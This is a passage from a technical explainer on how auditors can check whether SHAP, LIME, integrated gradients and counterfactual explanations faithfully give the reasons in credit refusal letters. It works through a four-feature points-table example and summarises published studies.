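The exact formula needs a score for every set of features, so 4 features require 16 scores and 20 require about a million. SHAP reduces the work by trying only some of the sets. It also usually replaces the single reference with a collection of past cases and averages over them. For tables of data, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100 past cases and 500 sampled sets. Tree SHAP, a version for decision trees, avoids sampling sets by using the structure of the trees. If the software samples, the auditor needs the number of samples and the random seed to reproduce the result.

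LIME invents applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, counting the most similar applicants more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Suppose each invented applicant has a 90% chance of keeping each of the declined applicant's marks. Without the penalty that LIME normally adds to keep weights small, the best fit gives 3.6 each to utilisation and short history, 3 to the missed payment and 2.5 to inquiries. The two largest reasons are now the two that the Shapley notice left out. If the chance is 50%, utilisation and short history get 2 each and rank last again. An auditor therefore has to know how similar the lender made the invented applicants to the real one. The weights also don't have to add up to the gap in scores; at 90% they sum to 12.7.

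Permutation importance is a global measure. The software shuffles one feature's values among many people and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The Wells Fargo paper *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* found that overdue accounts were important to its model overall. But one of the two declined applicants it examined had none, so overdue accounts could not be a reason for refusing that person.

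Integrated gradients suits neural networks, whose output changes smoothly. It moves in a straight line from the reference r to the applicant x and averages the slope of the model f for each feature along the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + α(x − r)) dα

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. The lender's table has jumps instead of slopes, but a smooth version would be 4uh + 3m + 2.5i, where each letter stands for a mark and runs from 0 to 1. The slope for utilisation is 4h, which rises steadily from 0 to 4 along the line and averages 2, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods can differ. If the joint term were 4u²h, integrated gradients would give utilisation 2.67 and history 1.33, while Shapley's formula would still give them 2 each.

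### Choosing the reference

The lender's file should record the reference, the treatment of correlated features, any grouping, the rule for ranking and the scale. Each of these can change the reasons in a letter even if the model and the applicant stay the same. The table shows the Shapley values for the declined applicant measured against four people who would all have got the loan:

| Marks the reference has | Reference's score | Utilisation | History | Missed payment | Inquiries |
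|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Missed payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilisation, missed payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilisation, short history | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

The attributions in every row add up to the correct gap. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, an exact sum shows that the attributions account for the chosen comparison, but it doesn't show that the reference was appropriate.

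The Wells Fargo researchers list several options for the reference profile. Lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best value for every feature, though the researchers consider percentiles such as the median more reasonable. A third option is the point on the approval line closest to the applicant. In their example, the researchers used the 75th percentile of each feature. The resulting reference had a 1.6% predicted probability of default, far below the 25% limit, while one declined applicant had a probability of 29.4%.

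They divided the gap on the log-odds scale, where the reference is at −4.12, the limit at −1.10 and the applicant at −0.88. About 93% of the gap lies between the reference and the limit, and 7% between the limit and the applicant. The attributions mostly explain why this person was not an excellent applicant, but the letter should explain why the bank refused them. A fall of 0.22 in the applicant's log-odds would have reversed the decision. Inquiries over 24 months and average card balance together contributed 0.30, so improving both might have been enough. However, a notice with two reasons would cite the age of the person's credit and the inquiries over 12 months.

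Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the notice has to explain why the lender declined the application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where she fell short. The official comments on Regulation B describe two selection methods, one of which also uses people at or just above the pass mark. In the loan example, everyone who scored 5.5 had a missed payment and many inquiries, so those two factors can't explain why they got a loan and she did not. Averaging over all of these people divides the whole gap of 4 between utilisation and history.

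The Wells Fargo researchers note two practical problems with using the closest point on the line. The line is itself an estimate, and a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. An average over people who narrowly qualified avoids the second problem, because it is the same for everyone. The lender still has to define "narrowly", since including the person who scored 4 would bring the missed payment and the inquiries back in.

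### Correlated features, groups and signs

When the reference is a collection of past applicants, the software fills in the features outside S from their records. It can draw the values from any past applicant, which researchers call interventional removal, or only from those who match the declined applicant on the features in S, which they call observational removal. The two methods give different results when features are correlated.

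Suppose a simpler model uses only utilisation, and gives 4 points if it is high. Half of past applicants have high utilisation, and the same half have high card debt. A new applicant who has both gets 4 points, which is 2 above the average. Interventional removal attributes all 2 points to utilisation. Observational removal attributes 1 to utilisation and 1 to card debt, because knowing that someone has high debt is enough to predict their score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that only the interventional version guarantees zero for a feature that never changes the output. A lender using the observational version could send a letter that cites a feature the model ignores.

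But interventional removal can produce profiles of people who could hardly exist, such as someone with high utilisation and no card debt. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its scores for them may be unreliable. The Wells Fargo researchers suggest grouping strongly correlated features and switching them together.

Grouping features can also change the reasons. The bank's second declined applicant had three features concerning overdue accounts, with attributions of 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, while credit age had 1.57. A notice with two reasons would therefore cite overdue accounts twice. When the three features were grouped, overdue accounts got 4.48 and credit age got 1.79, making credit age the second reason. The grouped figure differs from the sum of the three separate attributions, 4.55, so an auditor has to rerun the calculation with the group to check it.

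If the lender in the loan example grouped utilisation with history, the pair would get all 4 points and become the largest reason. However, a group may be too vague to give as a reason in a letter. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a positive value for a group of card features doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

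Attributions can also be negative. For the second declined applicant, the group of balance features had an attribution of −0.33, so it lowered the predicted risk compared with the reference. Yet it was the third-largest group by absolute size. A lender that ranks groups by absolute size and gives three reasons would wrongly tell this applicant that their balances counted against them. For a refusal letter, the lender should rank only the features that raised the risk.

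### Score, probability or decision

The lender can divide the score, the probability of default or the decision itself. Suppose that the log-odds of default equal the score minus 6, so that the limit of 6 points corresponds to a 50% probability. With the same applicant and the reference who has no marks, the Shapley values are:

| What the lender divides | Utilisation | History | Missed payment | Inquiries |
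|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in points | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Probability, in percentage points | 26 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| Decision (declined = 1, approved = 0) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two largest reasons change if the lender divides the probability, rather than the points, among the features. The probability rises most steeply near the limit, and the 4 joint points for high utilisation and a short history often carry an invented applicant across it. Dividing the decision makes the difference even greater, because nobody can score above 6 without both.

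The Wells Fargo researchers prefer log-odds because models are usually simpler on that scale, but their method also works with probabilities. If each feature adds its own points separately, the reasons come in the same order on both scales, so convenience is a reasonable basis for the choice. The lender needs a better argument when features interact, as they do here. An auditor can ask the lender to recalculate the reasons in a sample of notices on the other scale and count how many change.

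### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and for the reference. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no complete and linear method can guarantee better than random guessing about what happens when one feature changes, including whether the output will rise or fall and whether it will change at all.

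The proof keeps a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its behaviour further from her until the attribution reaches any chosen number. This works because the attribution also depends on the model's behaviour at the reference, which can be very different from the applicant. Two models can therefore have the same attribution and opposite behaviour near her.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that features vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover the lender's yes-or-no marks, but the same problem can occur with them. These three rules all give her the same score of 9.5 and the same attributions of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5:

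| Rule for high utilisation and short history | Her score without high utilisation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points if she has both | 5.5 | Approved |
| 2 points for each | 7.5 | Declined |
| 4 points if she has at least one | 9.5 | Declined |

Nobody could tell from the attributions whether paying down her cards would get her the loan.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular model may behave much better. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five containing tables and three containing images. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some tables, but not on images.

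A lender can avoid part of the problem by restricting its model. All these methods work for a purely linear model. The Wells Fargo researchers required their network's predicted risk never to fall as overdue accounts or inquiries increased. The direction of those effects is therefore known without attribution, though their size is not.

Despite this result, a statement such as "Compared with this reference, utilisation accounts for 2 of the 9.5 points" can still be accurate. But it doesn't follow that lower utilisation would reduce her score by 2, or that a feature with an attribution of zero has no effect. To test such effects, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect sensitivity to a group of ten features more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.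 For a points table, one run per change is enough.

### Misleading Shapley values and the replies

In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that even exactly calculated Shapley values can mislead. They describe a hypothetical college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For honours students, the model always predicts one. For others, the prediction depends on their subject and whether they come from an urban household. An urban honours student who studies science gets a prediction of one, and only her honours status affects that prediction. Yet honours status gets a Shapley value of 0, while her subject gets −0.5 and her household 0.08.

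Honours status gets an attribution of zero because its effects cancel out. With nothing known about the student, the average prediction is 1.42, and learning that she is an honours student lowers it to 1. If her subject is already known, the average is 0.5, and learning that she is an honours student raises it to 1. Lowering two of the predictions for arts students without honours, from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, makes honours status the most important feature, even though this student's own prediction stays the same.

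*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), a preliminary version of the article, examines how common such problems are across all 65,534 non-constant rules that give a yes-or-no answer from four yes-or-no features. It calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if the feature appears in none of the decision's sufficient reasons. In 62% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one case. This happened in about 10% of individual cases, and an irrelevant feature came first in only 0.16%. Most of these rules look nothing like a credit model, so the figures don't indicate how often real letters are wrong.

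One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) and answer that advocates of Shapley values had promised a zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction. The promise holds, at least with interventional removal, for a feature that never affects anyone's prediction. The student's subject gets a nonzero value because it affects other students' predictions. That may be acceptable in a comparison with the average student, but a refusal letter should not give a reason that had no bearing on the applicant's own decision.

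The critics keep Shapley's way of dividing a total. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame the problem on the use of average predictions for v(S), and show that it also occurs in models with smooth numerical outputs. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets zero. For the declined applicant, this gives the same values as dividing the decision, with utilisation and history at 0.42 each.

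These corrected values are harder to calculate. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) argues that no measure that respects relevance can be calculated efficiently in general, because even deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard for some very simple models. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the guarantee only on a sample of cases. An auditor who finds such values in a lender's file should ask which cases were in the sample, because the guarantee might not hold for cases outside it.

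*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender trains its model twice, and the first version relies on card balance while the second relies on utilisation, with equal accuracy. To be faithful to both versions, a ranking has to change between them, so it isn't stable. If it stays the same, it is wrong about one version unless it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. An auditor checking a past refusal should insist on faithfulness to the version that made the decision. Instability matters more if the lender retrains its model every month and applicants get different reasons for the same record.

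### An attribution is not a cause in the world

Every method described here measures how a model responds to its inputs, but people easily mistake the results for facts about borrowers. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values adds further complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. Predicting what would happen if an applicant changed one thing requires knowing what else would change with it. For example, she could lower her credit utilisation by opening another card, but applying for it would add an inquiry to her record.

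A feature may also predict default without causing it. The cut-off for inquiries may be predictive only because people in financial trouble apply for more loans. If she stopped applying, her score would eventually fall, but her finances would be no better. The letter can truthfully state that recent inquiries counted against her, but not that they made her less likely to repay.

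## Testing whether attributions are faithful to the model

Software can calculate Shapley values correctly and still leave the most useful reasons out of a refusal letter, as the lender's software did. The auditor therefore also has to test the attributions against the model, mostly by changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes. Researchers have devised several such tests, and the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

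### Removing the named features and keeping only them

In a removal test, the auditor replaces the features named in the explanation with the reference's values and reruns the model. If the model relied on those features, the score should fall sharply. In a keep-only test, the auditor replaces all the other features instead. If the named features were enough to produce the result, the score should stay high. The removal test measures what researchers call comprehensiveness, and the keep-only test measures sufficiency.

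The declined applicant scores 9.5, and the reference has no marks. Four possible two-reason letters give these results:

| Reasons in the letter | Fall in score when the auditor removes them | Score when the auditor keeps only them |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, missed payment | 7 | 3 |
| Utilisation, inquiries | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Missed payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation, short history | 4 | 4 |

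The removal test favours utilisation and the missed payment, because removing high utilisation takes away all 4 points that it and a short history add together. The keep-only test favours the missed payment and the inquiries, the reasons in the lender's letter, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history. Both results are correct, so rerunning the tests more carefully would not make them agree.

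Looking at the decision instead of the score doesn't help to choose between the letters. The applicant would get the loan if the auditor removed any two of her marks, and also if the auditor kept only two, since no two marks add up to more than 6. It does show that no two-reason letter can fully account for the refusal, since each of her sufficient reasons contains three facts.

The auditor also has to decide how to remove a feature and what to measure. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited language models that return probabilities instead of text. Deleting a word usually leaves natural text, whereas replacing it with a placeholder can introduce a symbol that the model never saw in training. In one of Delaunay's examples, two cues support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from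 98.9% to 94.3%, so an auditor who measures probabilities could conclude that the cue hardly matters.

Some researchers remove the features and then retrain the model. This shows how useful the features are to a new model, which is weak evidence about a decision the old model made.

### Predicting how much the score will change

Attributions are numbers, so the auditor can also treat them as predictions. If utilisation has an attribution of 2, then removing it should lower the score by 2. A measure called infidelity averages the squared errors of such predictions over many changes:

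infidelity = average of (sum of the changed features' attributions − actual fall in score)²

Lower infidelity is better. Suppose the auditor removes the applicant's marks one at a time. Her Shapley values are 2 for utilisation, 2 for history, 3 for the missed payment and 2.5 for inquiries, but her score actually falls by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The infidelity is therefore (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. The LIME weights calculated earlier from invented applicants who closely resembled her were 3.6, 3.6, 3 and 2.5, which gives an infidelity of 0.08. If the auditor instead tries every combination of marks, the infidelity is still 2 for the Shapley values but 2.64 for LIME. LIME predicts that removing utilisation and history together will lower the score by 7.2, when it actually falls by 4.

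Another measure, faithfulness correlation, checks only whether larger attributions go with larger falls. The auditor removes a fixed number of features at a time, and the choice of that number can reverse the result:

| Marks removed at a time | Correlation for the Shapley values | Correlation for the LIME weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.87 |

A lender could truthfully report a correlation of 0.95 for its Shapley values, or 0.99 for LIME, by choosing a favorable row. An auditor given such a figure should ask which changes the lender tested and rerun the test with different ones.

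### Comparing with random and correlated features

A fall of 7 points out of 9.5 is clearly large, but in a model with hundreds of features it can be hard to tell whether a change is large. The auditor can also remove randomly chosen features and compare the results.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested SHAP and LIME attributions on models that predict whether medical supplies will travel by air or by land and sea. Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for random features. However, 43 of the 47 features were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the destination was Zambia, so their averages were values that no real shipment could have. When the replacement values came from other shipments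 instead, the changes were 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points, so the unrealistic averages did not cause the gap between top-ranked and random features.

The study removed the features that mattered most to each model overall, so its result supports the global rankings but doesn't show that the explanation of any one shipment was right. An auditor checking refusal letters has to remove the features named in each applicant's own letter.

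Comparing a cited feature with correlated features is a harder test than comparing it with random ones. Suppose a letter gives high utilisation as a reason, and card debt is the feature most strongly correlated with it. The auditor changes each in turn. If changing card debt lowers the score just as much, the stated reason is in the right area of the applicant's finances but may not be the right feature.

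An attribution method that is faithful on one dataset may be less faithful on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) rated the faithfulness of feature rankings on a scale where random attributions score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 on house prices but 0.29 on wine quality, and LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31. A vendor's test results from another lender therefore can't replace testing the tool on this lender's model.

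### Repeating the run and nudging the input

Some methods can explain the same decision differently each time they run. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, notes that LIME is unstable because it generates its comparison cases at random. Suppose LIME generates 100 applicants for the loan example, and each has a 90% chance of keeping each of the declined applicant's features. In about 37% of runs, none of the 100 will lack both high utilisation and a short history. LIME then gives those two features exactly 4 each. In the other runs it gives them less, usually between 3 and 4.

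These differences would rarely change the letter, because both features would usually still rank above the missed payment at 3. The auditor should therefore count how often the stated reasons change between runs, as well as how much the numbers vary. If the reasons change, the lender can use more samples. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but that result may still be arbitrary.

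Retraining the model tests something else, because the model itself may change. When Balfaqih and Arief retrained their models on different samples of the data, the lists of the five most important features stayed fairly stable for the two tree-based models, with average overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76, where 1 means identical lists. For one neural network, the average was only 0.38. Lists from different types of model had an average overlap of 0.44, even though the models' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points.

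In a nudge test, the auditor changes the input slightly and checks whether the explanation changes too. The declined applicant uses 82% of her card limits. At 81% she would have the same four marks and the same score, so her letter should give the same reasons. But someone whose utilisation falls from 76% to 74% crosses the lender's 75% cut-off and loses the joint points, so an explanation with the same attributions would be wrong. The auditor therefore has to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the score.

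### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that alters the model instead of the input. Saliency maps are attributions that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. The test replaces a neural network's trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and produces the map again. The weights contain what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot depend much on that learning.

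For the lender's table, the auditor could swap the points assigned to the missed payment and the inquiries. The software should then give the inquiries 3 and the missed payment 2.5. If it still returns the old numbers, it isn't reading the model it is supposed to explain.

This test catches only gross failures. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), its results also depend on the images and the task. When the researchers used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the answer, two methods passed the modified test, which gave no reason to prefer either. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, found the test uninformative for a sales model that calculates its own explanations. One of three correctly working versions failed it.

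### Choosing a test by what the explanation is for

Shanklin and colleagues examined eight tests that researchers use. A lender's technical report may refer to them by these names:

| Test | What a faithful explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Infidelity | Predict the size of each change in the score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Give larger totals to sets of features whose removal lowers the score more |
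| Comprehensiveness | Name features whose removal lowers the score |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Rank features so that removing them from the top down lowers the score quickly |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Rank highest the features that change the prediction most when altered |
| Sufficiency | Name features that keep the score high on their own |
| Insertion AUC | Rank features so that restoring them from the top down raises the score quickly |
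| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Rank lowest the features that hardly change the prediction when altered |

In each test, the tester chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, which change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the changes into one number. For example, a fall in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour under both AOPC and comprehensiveness, but AOPC averages the falls over increasingly long lists of altered features.

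The tests can conflict even on a simple model. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes-or-no features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, then compared three explanations of a single prediction. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different explanation first.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests conflict because a list of features does not specify what it claims about the model. "Missed payment, recent inquiries" could mean that the applicant would have scored much lower without them, or that they would have given her a high score on their own. The removal test checks the first claim, and the keep-only test checks the second. Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that the tests are imperfect measurements of the same thing, because each measures exactly what it defines.

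The auditor therefore has to decide what an explanation means before choosing a test. Shanklin and colleagues base this decision on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They use the same considerations to choose a reference and to decide how to treat joint effects, but do not say whether a refusal letter should pass the removal test or the keep-only test.

For the same reasons, the removal test is more suitable for the applicant's letter. The letter should help her find errors in her record, so she needs to know which entries raised her score, and no rule requires the stated reasons to be enough for a refusal on their own. The keep-only test would be more useful to a loan officer deciding whether the cited facts justify a refusal. Infidelity is more suitable for a developer who relies on the sizes of the attributions.

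The auditor should also check that the test is independent of the method that produced the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the features with the largest Shapley values, as the Wells Fargo researchers proposed, always gives the best possible result on one version of faithfulness correlation. A lender that chose its reasons this way would pass that test automatically, so passing would not be evidence that it had chosen well.

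### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree as much as the tests do. In the loan example, Shapley values and LIME can give completely different top two reasons.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and the direction of their effects. All but one thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared directly.

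Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two lists have in common. The others take account of order, direction or both, or compare the rankings of chosen features. Agreement depends heavily on the length of the lists. For the declined applicant, agreement between the Shapley values and LIME is 0% for the top two features, but it would be 100% for the top four, because the model has only four features.

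The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal-justice data, they compared the five features each method ranked highest, out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so even unrelated methods would show at least 60% agreement. The methods disagreed more on the full rankings, which were negatively correlated for several defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. Disagreement was generally greater on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and it was at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression.

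In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. They often favoured KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples sets of features.

An auditor should ask which methods the lender tried, what each returned and why it chose the one it uses. A method's popularity is not a good reason to choose it. Agreement between methods is not enough to show that they are faithful, because they may share a fault, and methods that disagree may both describe the model accurately in different ways.

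### Vendors' tools on 3,000 refused applicants

The largest public test of these tools on lending data comes from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research group, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) invited seven technology companies to explain the same credit models. The data came from a credit bureau and covered 2009 to 2017. Two simple models used 44 features each, and two complex ones, a neural network and an XGBoost model, had access to 652.

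The researchers drew 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would refuse because it predicted more than a 10% chance of default. For each applicant, every tool had to identify four drivers, the features that mattered most to the refusal. Five of the tools came from companies, and the researchers added four open-source ones. Four of the nine tools ranked features by signed SHAP values, so they picked only features that raised the predicted risk. Two ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, and three used LIME.

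Blattner and colleagues tested fidelity in two ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with similar values on the four drivers and checked whether the model would also refuse that person. If it would not, something else must have mattered to the original refusal. In the change test, they changed the four drivers in the applicant's favour where possible and measured the effect on the predicted probability of default.

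| Model and method | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted default, percentage points | Approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, signed SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models, random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, signed SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | +1 | 2% |

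For the complex models, signed SHAP was clearly better on both tests, and LIME was little better than choosing features at random. The drivers signed SHAP identified always had more effect than the features most correlated with them, while LIME's did so only 56% of the time. Ranking by absolute size did worse than ranking by sign. The worst tool that ranked by absolute size had 24% of neighbours approved, compared with 6% for the worst that ranked by sign.

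For logistic regression, signed SHAP did better on the neighbour test, but LIME did better on the change test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME may do well here because it fits a linear model. If an auditor ran only one of these tests, their choice of method could depend on which one they ran.

A neighbour who matches an applicant on four features will often resemble that person on correlated features too. A feature that the model ignores can therefore do well on the neighbour test if it is closely related to one that the model uses. The change test avoids this by altering only the named features, but changing four features may have little effect in a model with hundreds. Even with the best tool, changing the named drivers got only 15% of the applicants approved. Many had predicted risks far above the limit, so the other 85% did not necessarily receive false reasons.

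Tools that did well on these tests also agreed with each other more. For the complex models, two signed SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four drivers, compared with 0.3 for two LIME tools. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned closely related features, such as different measures of late payment. When the researchers grouped the features into 14 categories, the average for signed SHAP rose to about 2.3. Grouping by loan product raised it to 3.1, but agreement is easy with only four categories. Three companies and one open-source tool all used versions of SHAP, so part of their agreement comes from using the same method.

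The drivers also differed between models. With signed SHAP, the neural network and the XGBoost model shared on average only 30% of their drivers for the same applicant. Both sets of drivers may be correct, since the two models could have learned different patterns.

### Good reasons and a path to approval

Blattner and colleagues separately asked the companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of 8 changes per applicant, which would have got 80% of applicants approved. The equivalent figures were 62 changes and 36% for XGBoost, and 137 changes and 27% for the neural network.

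The companies behind these averages took very different approaches. One got 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model but proposed 235 changes per person. Another proposed only four and got 7% approved. Many proposals were also unrealistic. For the neural network, 43% of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real credit records.

For each of the complex models, more than a third of applicants received a plan that shared no features with the four reasons for their refusal. An auditor therefore can't assume that a letter with faithful reasons will tell an applicant how to get a loan.

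The study's main limitation is that nobody knew the true drivers of the models' decisions. It could show that one tool did better than another, or better than random or correlated features, but not that the best tool had found the true reasons. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so they could not test how well the tools' output would translate into the standard phrases of a notice. The models had not gone through the repeated testing a bank would do before using them.

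FinRegLab's shorter overview of the project, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), nevertheless concludes that evaluators can assess these tools without knowing the correct explanations. That is true for comparing tools, but a lender that has chosen the best one still has to show that the reasons in its own letters are accurate.

### Checking the tests on models with known answers

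Auditors can test an attribution method on a model or dataset built so that the correct attributions are known. Delaunay planted simple rules in some of the test data and checked whether KernelSHAP could recover them. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, working in log-odds made KernelSHAP better at finding OR rules, where either of two features is enough, but worse at finding AND rules, which need both. The lender's 4 joint points are an AND rule, and the ranking of utilisation and history also depended on the scale.

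Iyer generated sales data with known effects of price cuts and promotions, and trained forecasting models on it. Each forecast came with an explanation of how much of it was due to the promotion plan. Iyer also sabotaged some models, for example by shuffling the prices in their training data. One check was for cases where a deeper price cut lowered the forecast. It caught all four models with shuffled prices, but also failed two tree-based models whose explanations were close to the truth. Because a test can raise false alarms, the auditor should find out how often it does before treating a failure as proof of a bad explanation.

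Iyer's study also shows that tests of faithfulness can't detect when a model has learned something false. When shops ran promotions mainly in weeks when demand was already high, the explanations from one neural network passed most of the checks but overstated the extra sales from promotions by 33% to 40%. They accurately described what the model had learned, but the model had attributed some of the effect of high demand to the promotions. A refusal letter should still be judged by whether it describes the model accurately.

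An auditor can test a lender's explanation software the same way by first running it on two points tables, one with the lender's AND rule and one with an OR rule instead. If the reasons are the same for both, as they are with Shapley values, the lender's letters may omit or misrank features that act together. Software that passes this check on four features may fail on a model with 652, so the auditor still has to run the removal tests on the letters in the sample.

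## Counterfactual explanations and what a person can do with them

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than an attribution, because a single run of the model shows whether it is true. Its usefulness is harder to establish, because a refused applicant may want to qualify next time or may think the decision was a mistake, and an explanation that helps in one case may not help in the other.

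### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output. For an applicant with record x, their method searches for an altered record x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two records. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the real record. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

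d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a change count less if the feature varies widely among people. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

The lender's points table is small enough to search by hand. In the applicant's own figures, the three minimal sets of changes identified earlier are:

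| Change | In her own figures | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation no longer high | From 82% to 75% | 5.5 |
| History no longer short | From 14 months to 24 | 5.5 |
| No missed payment and few recent inquiries | From one missed payment to none, and from 6 inquiries to 4 | 4 |

Removing the missed payment alone gives 6.5, and she is still declined.

Which of the three changes counts as smallest depends on how much each feature varies among the other people in the data. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20 percentage points for utilisation and 40 months for history. The utilisation change then has a distance of 7/20 = 0.35 and the history change 10/40 = 0.25, so the software would recommend waiting ten months. If the deviation for history were 20 months, its distance would be 0.5 and the software would recommend lowering utilisation. If more than half of applicants have never missed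 a payment, the deviation for the third change is zero, and the formula would have to divide by zero. An auditor should ask how the lender's software handles such features.

Barocas and colleagues object that this kind of scaling is arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in the same job might count as much as $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. They suggest measuring how much money, effort or time a change would take, but this differs from one person to the next.

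### Testing whether the change is any use

An auditor can put the same questions to every counterfactual in the sample. These are the answers for a letter telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with utilisation of 75% or lower:

| Question | What the auditor does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reverse the decision? | Enters the figures from the letter and reruns the whole process | Yes, she scores 5.5 |
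| Is it small? | Looks for smaller changes that also work | Yes, 76% would still count as high |
| Is it possible? | Checks that the values can occur | Yes |
| Is it within her power? | Compares it with a list of features that people can change | Yes, if she can repay about 9% of her card debt |
| Is it plausible? | Works out what else the action would change | Yes, repaying debt adds no marks |
| Does it survive retraining? | Tries it on other versions of the model | Depends on the lender's future models |
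| Do other groups face harder changes? | Compares the cheapest changes across groups | Requires the whole sample |

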